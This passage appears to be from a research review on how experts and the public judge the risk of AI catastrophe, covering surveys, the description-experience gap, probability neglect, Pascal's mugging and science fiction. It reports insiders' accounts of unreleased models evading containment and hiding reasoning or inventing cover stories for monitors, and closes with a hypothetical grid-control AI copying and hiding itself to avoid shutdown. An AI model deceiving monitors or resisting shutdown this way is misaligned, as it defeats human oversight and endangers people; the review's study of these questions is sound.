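Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance makes people calm, because worry may lead people to read about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that people who seek out discussions of the risk tend to be worried already. Before the event, at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%, though the two surveys differed in wording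 as well as date.

People's jobs may also explain both their knowledge and their worry. Only about 20 to 25 of Field's respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with that statement, because their answers add up to nine and a single "agree" would have made the total at least ten. If all seven knew the term, a little over a fifth of the others who knew it trusted the off switch, and the remaining gap could be chance.

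The same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion. Field's more worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could claim that ignorance of engineering causes alarm. People who know the technical terms of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that astronomers are sceptical because they haven't learned the terms. To find out whether knowledge changes minds, researchers have to teach people and measure whether their views change. Field tried this with short readings, which had no clear effect.

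Prominent sceptics, at least, do not seem to lack facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. Across more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, opponents rarely disagreed about present facts. They mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures.

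This does not rule out ignorance of the arguments, because instrumental convergence is itself a causal claim. But guests on a long technical podcast are better informed than most engineers, and LeCun has debated these claims for a decade. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for people who have never had to defend their opinion.

### Researchers inside and outside the frontier companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes 25 interviews from August and September 2025, which suggest that working on the most capable models does not make people harder to alarm. The interviews asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI, until the process no longer needs people. This would not have to end in catastrophe, but it would leave people little time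 to notice and correct mistakes.

Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Company staff mostly saw a clear path from current methods to AI that can do AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and their managers encouraged it, while academics often said they had given it little thought.

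Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though a larger group, mostly academics, worried little about it.

Views did not split cleanly between company staff and outsiders. Sixteen people expressed doubt at some point in their interviews that the improvements would feed on one another. Only 14 interviewees had never worked at a frontier company, so at least two of the 16 were current or former staff. One company researcher expected the change to be gradual, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

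Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through their own contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. They also used Claude to classify many of the answers, and did not measure whether a second person would sort the themes the same way. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how researchers explain their opinions than of how many hold each one.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the divide between AI company staff and outsiders over the pace of progress. People who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join the companies. Company staff see progress at close range. The companies also answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A former company researcher favoured the second explanation, attributing the difference to "having first-person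 experience of how fast things have gone".

Researchers could separate these explanations by following people who move from universities to the companies. Those people should already expect rapid progress before they leave if believers select themselves, or come to expect it after they arrive if experience persuades people. The four former employees had mixed views, and four people are too few to settle the question.

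Early access to new models could matter a great deal when progress is fast. In 2025 a doctoral student told Field and colleagues that the language models of the time could not produce groundbreaking ideas. About a year later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The student may have been right about the 2025 models, but people working with later ones could have changed their minds months before the public had a reason to.

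### What staff see before release

In 2026, many people who worked with unreleased models became more worried. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought engineers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

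These employees know AI well but do not feel in control of it. In the psychometric research, familiarity and control often go together because people usually learn to manage hazards they have long lived with. But staff who watch a model get around its restrictions become more familiar with it while losing confidence that it can be controlled.

Their reports still come from people who chose to talk to a journalist, and nobody has published a survey of staff at either company showing how many agree. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That would fit the idea that access causes concern, since senior staff presumably see more. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost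 touch with how severe the risks were. Senior people may also have joined early because they were already worried.

Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, he wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race. Both companies have powerful unreleased models, so if Coxon is right, access to them can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which probably attracts people who are already worried.

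Insiders' worry may not come from a worked-out argument either. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, guessed that many who signed the July letter on pacing AI development had "just a general sense of uneasiness", Nolan reported. Fear can spread through a workplace as easily as calm can, and employees who are used to AI may rely on their feelings about it as much as the public does.

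### Knowing about AI and using it

Studies of the public have had mixed results on whether people who know more about AI see more risk in it, partly because knowing about AI and using it seem to have different effects.

*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed the answers of 3,915 people from a representative Dutch panel. People who were more familiar with things such as generative AI, algorithms and deepfakes saw slightly more risk in automating more healthcare decisions, while those who used chatbots for health questions saw slightly less. People's confidence in their own AI skills made no significant difference.

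The effects were tiny. On a seven-point scale, a one-standard-deviation rise in familiarity was associated with about a tenth of a point more perceived risk, and the same rise in chatbot use with just under a fifth of a point less. Most respondents had rarely or never asked a chatbot about their health, and those who had asked may have done so because they already trusted it.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern from earlier work by Lee and others, in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks and people who had used it tended to see its benefits. In the paper's own survey of 960 Americans, most people recognised failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of failures in how companies develop AI, such as careless data collection. Loss of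 control would also begin with how companies train and deploy AI, so a skilled user could easily miss the warning signs.

Another study found that how much people said they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were about it. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible problems, including superintelligence and giving up control to AI. The correlation between self-reported knowledge and concern was −0.06. Only ten participants called themselves experts, so the study can't show how expertise affects concern.

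In an older survey of 402 Americans, from June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that people more at ease with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants also disagreed that AI would take over the world. Most Americans had not yet used a chatbot at the time, and opinion has since changed a lot.

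Wider use has not made the American public comfortable with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots by February 2026, far more than in the summer of 2024, yet more adults expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. Young people used AI the most and were also the most likely to expect harm, as Sheera (2026) noted in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*. That headline goes further than the comparison between age groups supports, because the heaviest users within each age group could still be the most optimistic, and young people have other reasons to worry, such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

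Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned that a technology would end the human race. The figures were 43% and 41% in a poll reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*. The question covered every technology, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

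*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that 664 engineering students were also sharply divided between low and high estimates of the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI. Neither department nor gender was significantly related to their estimates. The researchers suggest that some students may think about present and future AI in conflicting ways, which would let them rely on a chatbot every day and still expect disaster.

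Years of using released products could still make catastrophe seem less likely, because people tend to give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when someone tells them the odds. An engineer who has used a coding assistant thousands of times without a disaster has good evidence that it is safe for coding, but that experience is much weaker evidence about the safety of a future system that can work for weeks unsupervised and has a reason to avoid being shut down.

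## How do people judge rare disasters that have never happened?

People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read its odds, and too little when they learn the odds by experience. Psychologists now call this the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduced it with the example of a doctor and a parent who know the same statistics about a childhood vaccine but disagree about giving it. Official figures for one combined vaccine put seizures at about one child in 14,000. The parent has only this figure, while the doctor has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure.

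### Learning the odds by experience

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa six choices between gambles. In one, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, to see what outcomes it gave, before choosing once for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

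The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times, so many saw the large loss too rarely or not at all. Of the 25 who sampled this gamble, 12 saw the loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 chose to gamble, compared with only six of the other 13. The results of later presses predicted people's choices better than those of earlier ones, so a loss seen long ago may influence people less than one seen recently.

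Even careful people can miss rare events in small samples. Suppose 100 people each try something 100 times, and it goes wrong 1% of the time. Each person has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of never seeing it go wrong. About 37 people will see no failures, another 37 will see exactly one, which matches the true rate, and 26 will see two or more. More people will underestimate the risk than overestimate it, though none has made a mistake in reasoning.

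Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average description-experience gap was 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 points in the 2004 experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, and almost disappeared when both options were gambles. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

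Some psychologists think small samples fully explain why people who learn the odds by sampling choose differently from people who read them. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes this objection, which Fox and Hadar raised in 2006, that people who sample only a little have different information from people who read the odds. Wulff and colleagues agreed that small samples were the largest cause of the difference. But among people whose samples roughly matched the true odds, they still found a difference in five of the six problems they could check.

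An engineer who uses AI every day is like the students with the buttons. A thousand tasks without a disaster is good evidence that the rate of disaster on such tasks is below about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. But the record can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. And however large or small the risk of human extinction has been, anyone alive to look back will find that it hasn't happened.

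The gap could also help explain why some staff of frontier AI companies are alarmed, since they have recently watched unreleased models get around their restrictions. But an explanation that fits both calm users and alarmed insiders is hard to prove wrong. The experiments also used small sums and fixed odds, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### How ten people who agree can split into two camps

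People given the same probability may also respond to it differently. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss ($4 multiplied by the chance of losing it), except at 1%. There the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

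McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%. Bids split in the same way and stayed split through 50 rounds. People had little opportunity to learn from those rounds, since about 60% of the time a 1% risk doesn't occur even once in 50 rounds. The people who bid nothing may have been treating any probability below some personal cutoff as zero, which is called a threshold response.

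Ten engineers could all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still disagree about whether to take it seriously, if they have different cutoffs for ignoring a risk. Suppose their cutoffs are 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The five with cutoffs below 5% treat the risk as real, and some of them want governments to act at once. The other five treat it as zero, and might sincerely call it science fiction while giving it one chance in 20. In a survey, all ten would give the same probability but split evenly on whether the risk deserved attention. If new evidence then raised everyone's estimate to 9%, seven of the ten would take the risk seriously.

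The example shows only that thresholds could produce such a split. McClelland and colleagues found two camps only at 1%, and people may not round 5% down to zero as readily. Their experiment also used exact odds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), a later insurance experiment with large sums at stake, again found many people who would pay nothing and many who would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest paid more. The odds of an AI catastrophe are extremely vague, so this evidence suggests that fewer people would ignore it than would ignore a well-measured risk of the same size.

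Ignoring small risks can be sensible. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) argues that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, which can stop people from buying insurance that would be good value. An engineer who guesses that AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to spend a week reading about it. But if most engineers make the same choice, the profession will hold an opinion that few of its members have examined.

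A risk small enough for one person to ignore can still matter for a country. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) points out that an individual may reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator should not if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them would die. He also cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Over two trips a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to about 1%, which many of them might have taken seriously.

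### When dread hides the odds

Strong feelings can instead make people overreact to a small risk. Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that might end badly for them. These were the median answers.

| What might happen | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but not dangerous electric shock | $7 | $10 |

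People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. They paid less than 50% more to avoid a near-certain shock than an unlikely one, although the near-certain shock was 99 times as likely. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is.

Sunstein's own experiment only weakly supports the idea that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that it was cancer, and others read a gruesome description of it. When the risk was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the average payment was 173% higher among students who had not read the description and 81% higher among those who had, but the difference between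 these increases was not statistically significant. Even the first group offered less than three times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, so people seem to be insensitive to differences between small probabilities even without strong emotion.

Naming a vivid cause can also make people's answers inconsistent. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. AI researchers seem to have shown the same effect in 2023, when they gave higher estimates if the question named loss of control.

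Sceptics could use these findings to argue that people who warn of catastrophe are too frightened to think about the odds, which is probably true of some. One way to check is to ask a worried person which measures they would want if the risk were 0.1% instead of 20%. Someone who would want exactly the same measures may be neglecting probability. But if the choice is only between stopping and continuing, they may also think that a 0.1% risk is enough reason to stop, in which case a 20% risk is too.

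Probability neglect can also lead people to overlook real risks. Sunstein argues that people who feel very warmly about something, such as cigarettes or herbal cures in some communities, are unlikely to think about its dangers even when harm is quite probable. Engineers who are enthusiastic about AI might overlook its dangers in the same way.

### Is losing everyone worse than losing almost everyone?

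How people judge a disaster also depends on how bad they think it would be. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill roughly 7.9 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. If only these deaths matter, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also prevent all later generations from existing.

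Most people seem to disagree with him. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people from the British and American public and British students. Participants thought that human extinction should be prevented, but not that it would be uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps people think about the loss of the species when animals die out, but about individual deaths when humans do.

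An argument that rests on the value of future generations will therefore leave many listeners unmoved, even if they accept its estimate of the risk. That could help explain why some technical people give AI catastrophe a low priority, but not why they think it unlikely. The German AI experts who doubted that AI would destroy humanity still rated that outcome as worse than the public did.

### Do researchers simply disagree about the facts?

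In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers' probabilities of AI catastrophe ranged from zero to 50% or more. Rounding can't account for a spread that wide, and neither can thresholds, because researchers who differed only in their thresholds would give similar probabilities and act on them differently.

People can reach very different estimates of a disaster's probability without holding an extreme opinion about any single step leading to it. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires people to build AI more capable than themselves, the AI to have harmful aims that nobody intended, and people to fail to stop it. One researcher gives these steps chances of 60%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Another gives them 90%, 50% and 50%. Multiplying the chances gives 1.2% for the first researcher and 22.5% for the second, almost 19 times as high.

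The evidence mostly favours this explanation for the spread of estimates. The arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast were mainly about the future, and researchers in industry gave the same median as academics, so uneventful experience is unlikely to be the main cause of low estimates. Experience and feeling could still influence the numbers people multiply. For example, a researcher who has never seen a model resist correction may find the last step hard to imagine.

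Psychology seems more useful for explaining why some people's own probability estimates affect them so little. Few researchers named extinction as their main worry in 2024, although a typical estimate of its probability the year before was 5%. Some may have treated 5% as zero, and others may have put more certain harms first.

### Pascal's mugging

Some sceptics think the argument for worrying about extinction is a trick with large numbers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the trick "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God.

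A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use secret powers to kill a quadrillion people if he doesn't get it. His victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. A quadrillion deaths multiplied by one in a trillion is 1,000 expected deaths, so a victim who always minimises expected deaths should pay. If the victim lowers the probability to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can threaten a thousand times as many people, which brings the expected deaths back to 1,000. Someone who reasons this way can be made to meet any demand if the threat is large enough.

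One way out is to ignore extremely small probabilities, which means adopting a threshold response on purpose. It is hard to decide where to put the cutoff, since many risks that are negligible one at a time, like the risk of a single car journey, add up to something serious. Another way out is to treat a claim as less likely the larger the numbers in it, so that the stranger gains nothing by making the threat bigger.

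Whether worry about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on the probability of extinction. The table multiplies three estimates of that probability by eight billion people and leaves out future generations.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, over a century | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Median superforecaster in 2022, by 2100 | 0.38% | About 30 million |
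| A typical answer from AI researchers in 2023 | 5% | 400 million |

If Ng is right, extinction by AI is a minor hazard compared with road accidents, which kill more than a million people every year. Someone who accepted Ng's figure and still ranked AI above every other problem would have to appeal to trillions of future people, and the objection would be fair. If the probability is 5%, or even 0.38%, the case for concern doesn't depend on future people or astronomical numbers. Many published estimates are 5% or more, so the objection fails against the people who hold them.

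A sceptic can still reply that nobody has measured the 5%, and that a mugger's threat would not become credible just because a frightened victim put it at 5%. This doubt is reasonable, especially as researchers' answers shift with the wording of the question. But it is no longer Pascal's mugging, because the sceptic is now disputing whether the probability is really 5%, not whether a tiny probability should count.

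The problem can also return when one person decides what to do. Even if the risk is 5%, someone who changes career to work on AI safety might lower it by only one chance in a billion. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still save eight lives on average, though the person will almost certainly make no difference. People who vote or join a campaign face similar odds, and few of them consider it a Pascal's mugging. A government or a frontier AI company could change the risk by far more, so the problem hardly applies to them.

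### Is "low-probability" the right description?

Ng's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is clearly low, while Roman Yampolskiy's is 99%. Whether the estimates in between count as low depends on what they are compared with. Hertwig and colleagues defined a rare event as one with a chance of 20% or less, which would include most researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe. In the insurance research that Sunstein reviews, low probabilities are often between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a 5% chance is at least 5,000 times as high.

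The period also matters. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,950 each year, while over ten years it is about 1 in 195. Two of the three wordings of AI Impacts' direct question in 2023 gave no deadline, so a respondent who answered 5% might have meant either period or a much longer one.

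## What do science-fiction stories do to the judgement?

Films and novels about murderous machines could make AI catastrophe seem more likely, by giving people a vivid picture of something nobody has lived through, or less likely, by tying it to a genre everyone knows is invented. Both effects appeared in one study of a disaster film, though they were small. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on technical people judging AI.

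### How a film can work like a memory

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether an English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most chose the first letter because words that begin with R come to mind more easily, but R is more common as the third letter. This is an example of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

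Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviewed evidence that people judge dangers by how easily they recall examples. People asked about causes of death thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which kills about 16 times as many. Their errors correlated closely with newspaper coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89 for the two newspapers researchers checked. The same habit can lead people to underestimate dangers they haven't seen. People on flood plains seem to expect nothing much worse than the floods they remember, and Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever seen it happen.

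Someone who has seen *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity, has something to recall when a colleague mentions loss of control. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018), wrote that he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" about autonomous weapons. Even technical papers occasionally cite Skynet as a negative vision of AI, according to *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022).

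Yudkowsky also blamed anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever figure comes up first and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 15 and 45 among those who saw 65. He reasoned that if a random number can have that effect, a whole book or television series might have a larger one, even on people who know it is fiction. But he cited no experiment with films, which, unlike the wheel, don't supply a number.

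Storytellers add detail, which can also make a story more convincing than it should be. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

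### Arguing from things that never happened

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, people began by asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They seemed to treat the plot as something that had happened on another planet much like Earth, though he didn't think they believed the films. As a result, "didn't that lead to nuclear war" sounded like an appeal to history.

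A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one outcome, describe it in detail and make it entertaining. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity dies out suddenly and without warning. Bostrom thought that this ending may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but that it would be dull to watch.

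Neither sceptics nor people who worry about AI can use *The Terminator* as evidence, because James Cameron would have been about as likely to make it whether AI was going to turn on people or be harmless. By Bayes' rule, the film multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about one, so someone who put the chance at 5% before seeing it should still put it at 5% afterwards. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about an imaginary novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer might call the novel naive and apocalyptic, but only astronomy and the historical record can show how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

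A listener has good reason to discount plot elements in a forecast, such as a villain, a decisive battle or a last-minute rescue, because the forecaster probably borrowed them from fiction. The rest of the forecast still needs an answer. The UCL survey respondent who was not worried about "HAL9000-like" AI had rejected a film character, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on such a character.

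Yudkowsky worried most about the questions people fail to ask when they start from a film. Someone who begins with *The Matrix* wonders who would win a war between humans and machines, and is less likely to wonder how many kinds of AI people could build or how much depends on the way they build the first ones. A sceptic who has shown that a robot war is silly may then feel that the whole subject is closed.

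### When a claim sounds absurd

People who use the absurdity heuristic reject a claim because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence for it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky accepted that this often works, since most things that sound impossible do not happen. He thought it misleads people when they could calculate the answer instead. A balloon that falls upwards sounds absurd, but anyone who knows why things fall can work out that a helium balloon will rise. He thought it also misleads people when they ignore good abstract evidence because the conclusion offends common sense, and when they judge the distant future, because what counts as normal changes so much in 50 years. In 1913 the accusers of the radio pioneer Lee de Forest called it "absurd" to claim that a human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

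Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by saying "Absurd!" Some of his readers objected that he had picked strange ideas that came true and left out the many that didn't. One quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Another recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out about right.

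One way to score forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, so a higher score is better. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them comes true. A forecaster who gave each claim a 1% chance gave a probability of 0.01 to the one that came true and 0.99 to each of the other nine being false, so the score is 0.01 × 0.99^9, or about 0.009.

| Chance given to each of the ten claims | Score |
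|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.00098 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.0091 |
| 0.1% | 0.00099 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 |

The readers were right that strangeness is evidence. If about one strange claim in ten comes true, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance scores about nine times better than one who says "I don't know". At 0.1% the two score about the same, and at one in 10 million, the chance that Ng gave to extinction by AI, the forecaster scores almost 10,000 times worse. At that rate, strangeness justifies a low estimate, but one as low as Ng's would need other reasons. Nobody knows the real share of strange claims that come true, because nobody keeps a full list of the claims that people once found absurd.

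People also cannot investigate every strange claim they hear. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a mistake to reject evolution without a thought on the grounds that monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. He finds it harder to say how to avoid such mistakes, and dislikes the suggestion that other people will notice them and object. An engineer who hears about AI catastrophe for the first time has the same problem, and has no calculation to fall back on.

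Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris discuss the end of humanity calmly because they associate the phrase with prophecy, novels and films. He thought they treated it as a "separate magisterium", a realm with its own rules, but admitted that he was relying only on his own observations.

### What surveys and experiments found

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) is the best survey of familiar AI stories, and it covers a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI rated eight statements on ten-point scales, four based on common hopes about AI and four on common fears. Cave and colleagues counted the three highest scores as "likely" and the three lowest as "unlikely".

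| AI might... | Had heard this | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make people over-reliant on machines and replace them | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 7% |
| please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% |
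| let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |

Across the eight statements, the share of people who had heard a story and the share who thought it likely correlated at about 0.82. The availability heuristic predicts this link, but so does the simpler explanation that people hear more about things that are more likely to happen. Cave and colleagues named the third statement "Uprising", although it mentions no revolt or deaths. Nearly twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely, and 45% were concerned about it, so the idea's long history in films had not led the British public to dismiss it.

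When 622 people described AI in their own words, about a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, such as the film *A.I.* or *The Terminator*. *Great Expectations?* points out that people's fears about robots match typical science-fiction plots, but that may be because writers and the public worry about the same things.

Experiments can separate these possibilities. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter described one on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and tested whether calling them "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would be thinking of science fiction when asked about the weapons.

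Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor a reminder of science fiction significantly changed overall opposition to autonomous weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but only the most devoted fans showed this pattern. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference to support for a ban. The null result counts against both effects of fiction, since the label neither frightened people nor made them laugh the subject off. Devoted fans may be more common among technical people than among the general public, and if technical people react as the fans did, science fiction would make them more worried.

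Stories can change beliefs, but usually only a little. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) pooled 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. That accounts for about 3% of the variation in beliefs. The evidence was mixed on whether it matters if the story is fiction.

### The film that raised concern and lowered belief

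*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, shows climate change freezing the northern hemisphere within days. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached people who had just bought tickets for the film at a cinema in Norwich, England, and had 301 of them answer the same questions before and after watching it.

After people watched the film, their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most (61%) did not change their answer, while 26% became more concerned and 12% less. Their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32, on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). Lowe and colleagues thought that viewers had become more anxious about climate change but had classed the film's extreme events as science fiction.

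Eleven of the viewers discussed the film a month later. One said that it was "so fairytale that it was completely lost", and asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day. Another said that the pictures had made the danger more real to him than a page of statistics, but complained that he couldn't tell where the truth ended and Hollywood began.

This is the closest evidence to what may happen with AI, because the film exaggerated a risk that scientists took seriously, and viewers came out more worried but less convinced. Both changes were small. Lowe and colleagues had no comparison group who watched a different film, so some people may have changed their answers only because they were answering a second time.

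A science-fiction setting may also affect how carefully people read, but the results conflict. In one pair of experiments, readers understood a story less well when it had a science-fiction setting. Gavaler and Johnson (2020) later found no difference in comprehension or in how much literary merit readers saw. Neither result concerns whether readers believed the events could happen.

Recent experiments on AI news have tested the wording of articles, but nobody seems to have tested the pictures of robots that often illustrate them. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) had people read one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work beside people in factories. Each article was positive or negative and covered autonomy, safety or jobs. The framing affected how people weighed the risks against the benefits. That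 is some reason to expect news coverage to matter, but a negative article about factory safety is very different from a picture of Skynet.

### One claim told twice

Suppose that someone wants to warn that people could lose control of a powerful AI system and that very many would die. The warning could take the form of a film plot:

A military computer becomes conscious, decides that humanity is its enemy and launches the world's nuclear missiles. Robot soldiers hunt the survivors, who fight back.

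It could also take the form of an engineering failure:

"A company trains an AI system to run power grids and rewards it for avoiding interruptions. Shutting it down counts as an interruption, so it copies itself to other computers and hides the copies. When engineers finally notice, they can't find every copy, and their attempts to remove it cause blackouts that kill millions."

| | Film plot | Engineering failure |
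|---|---|---|
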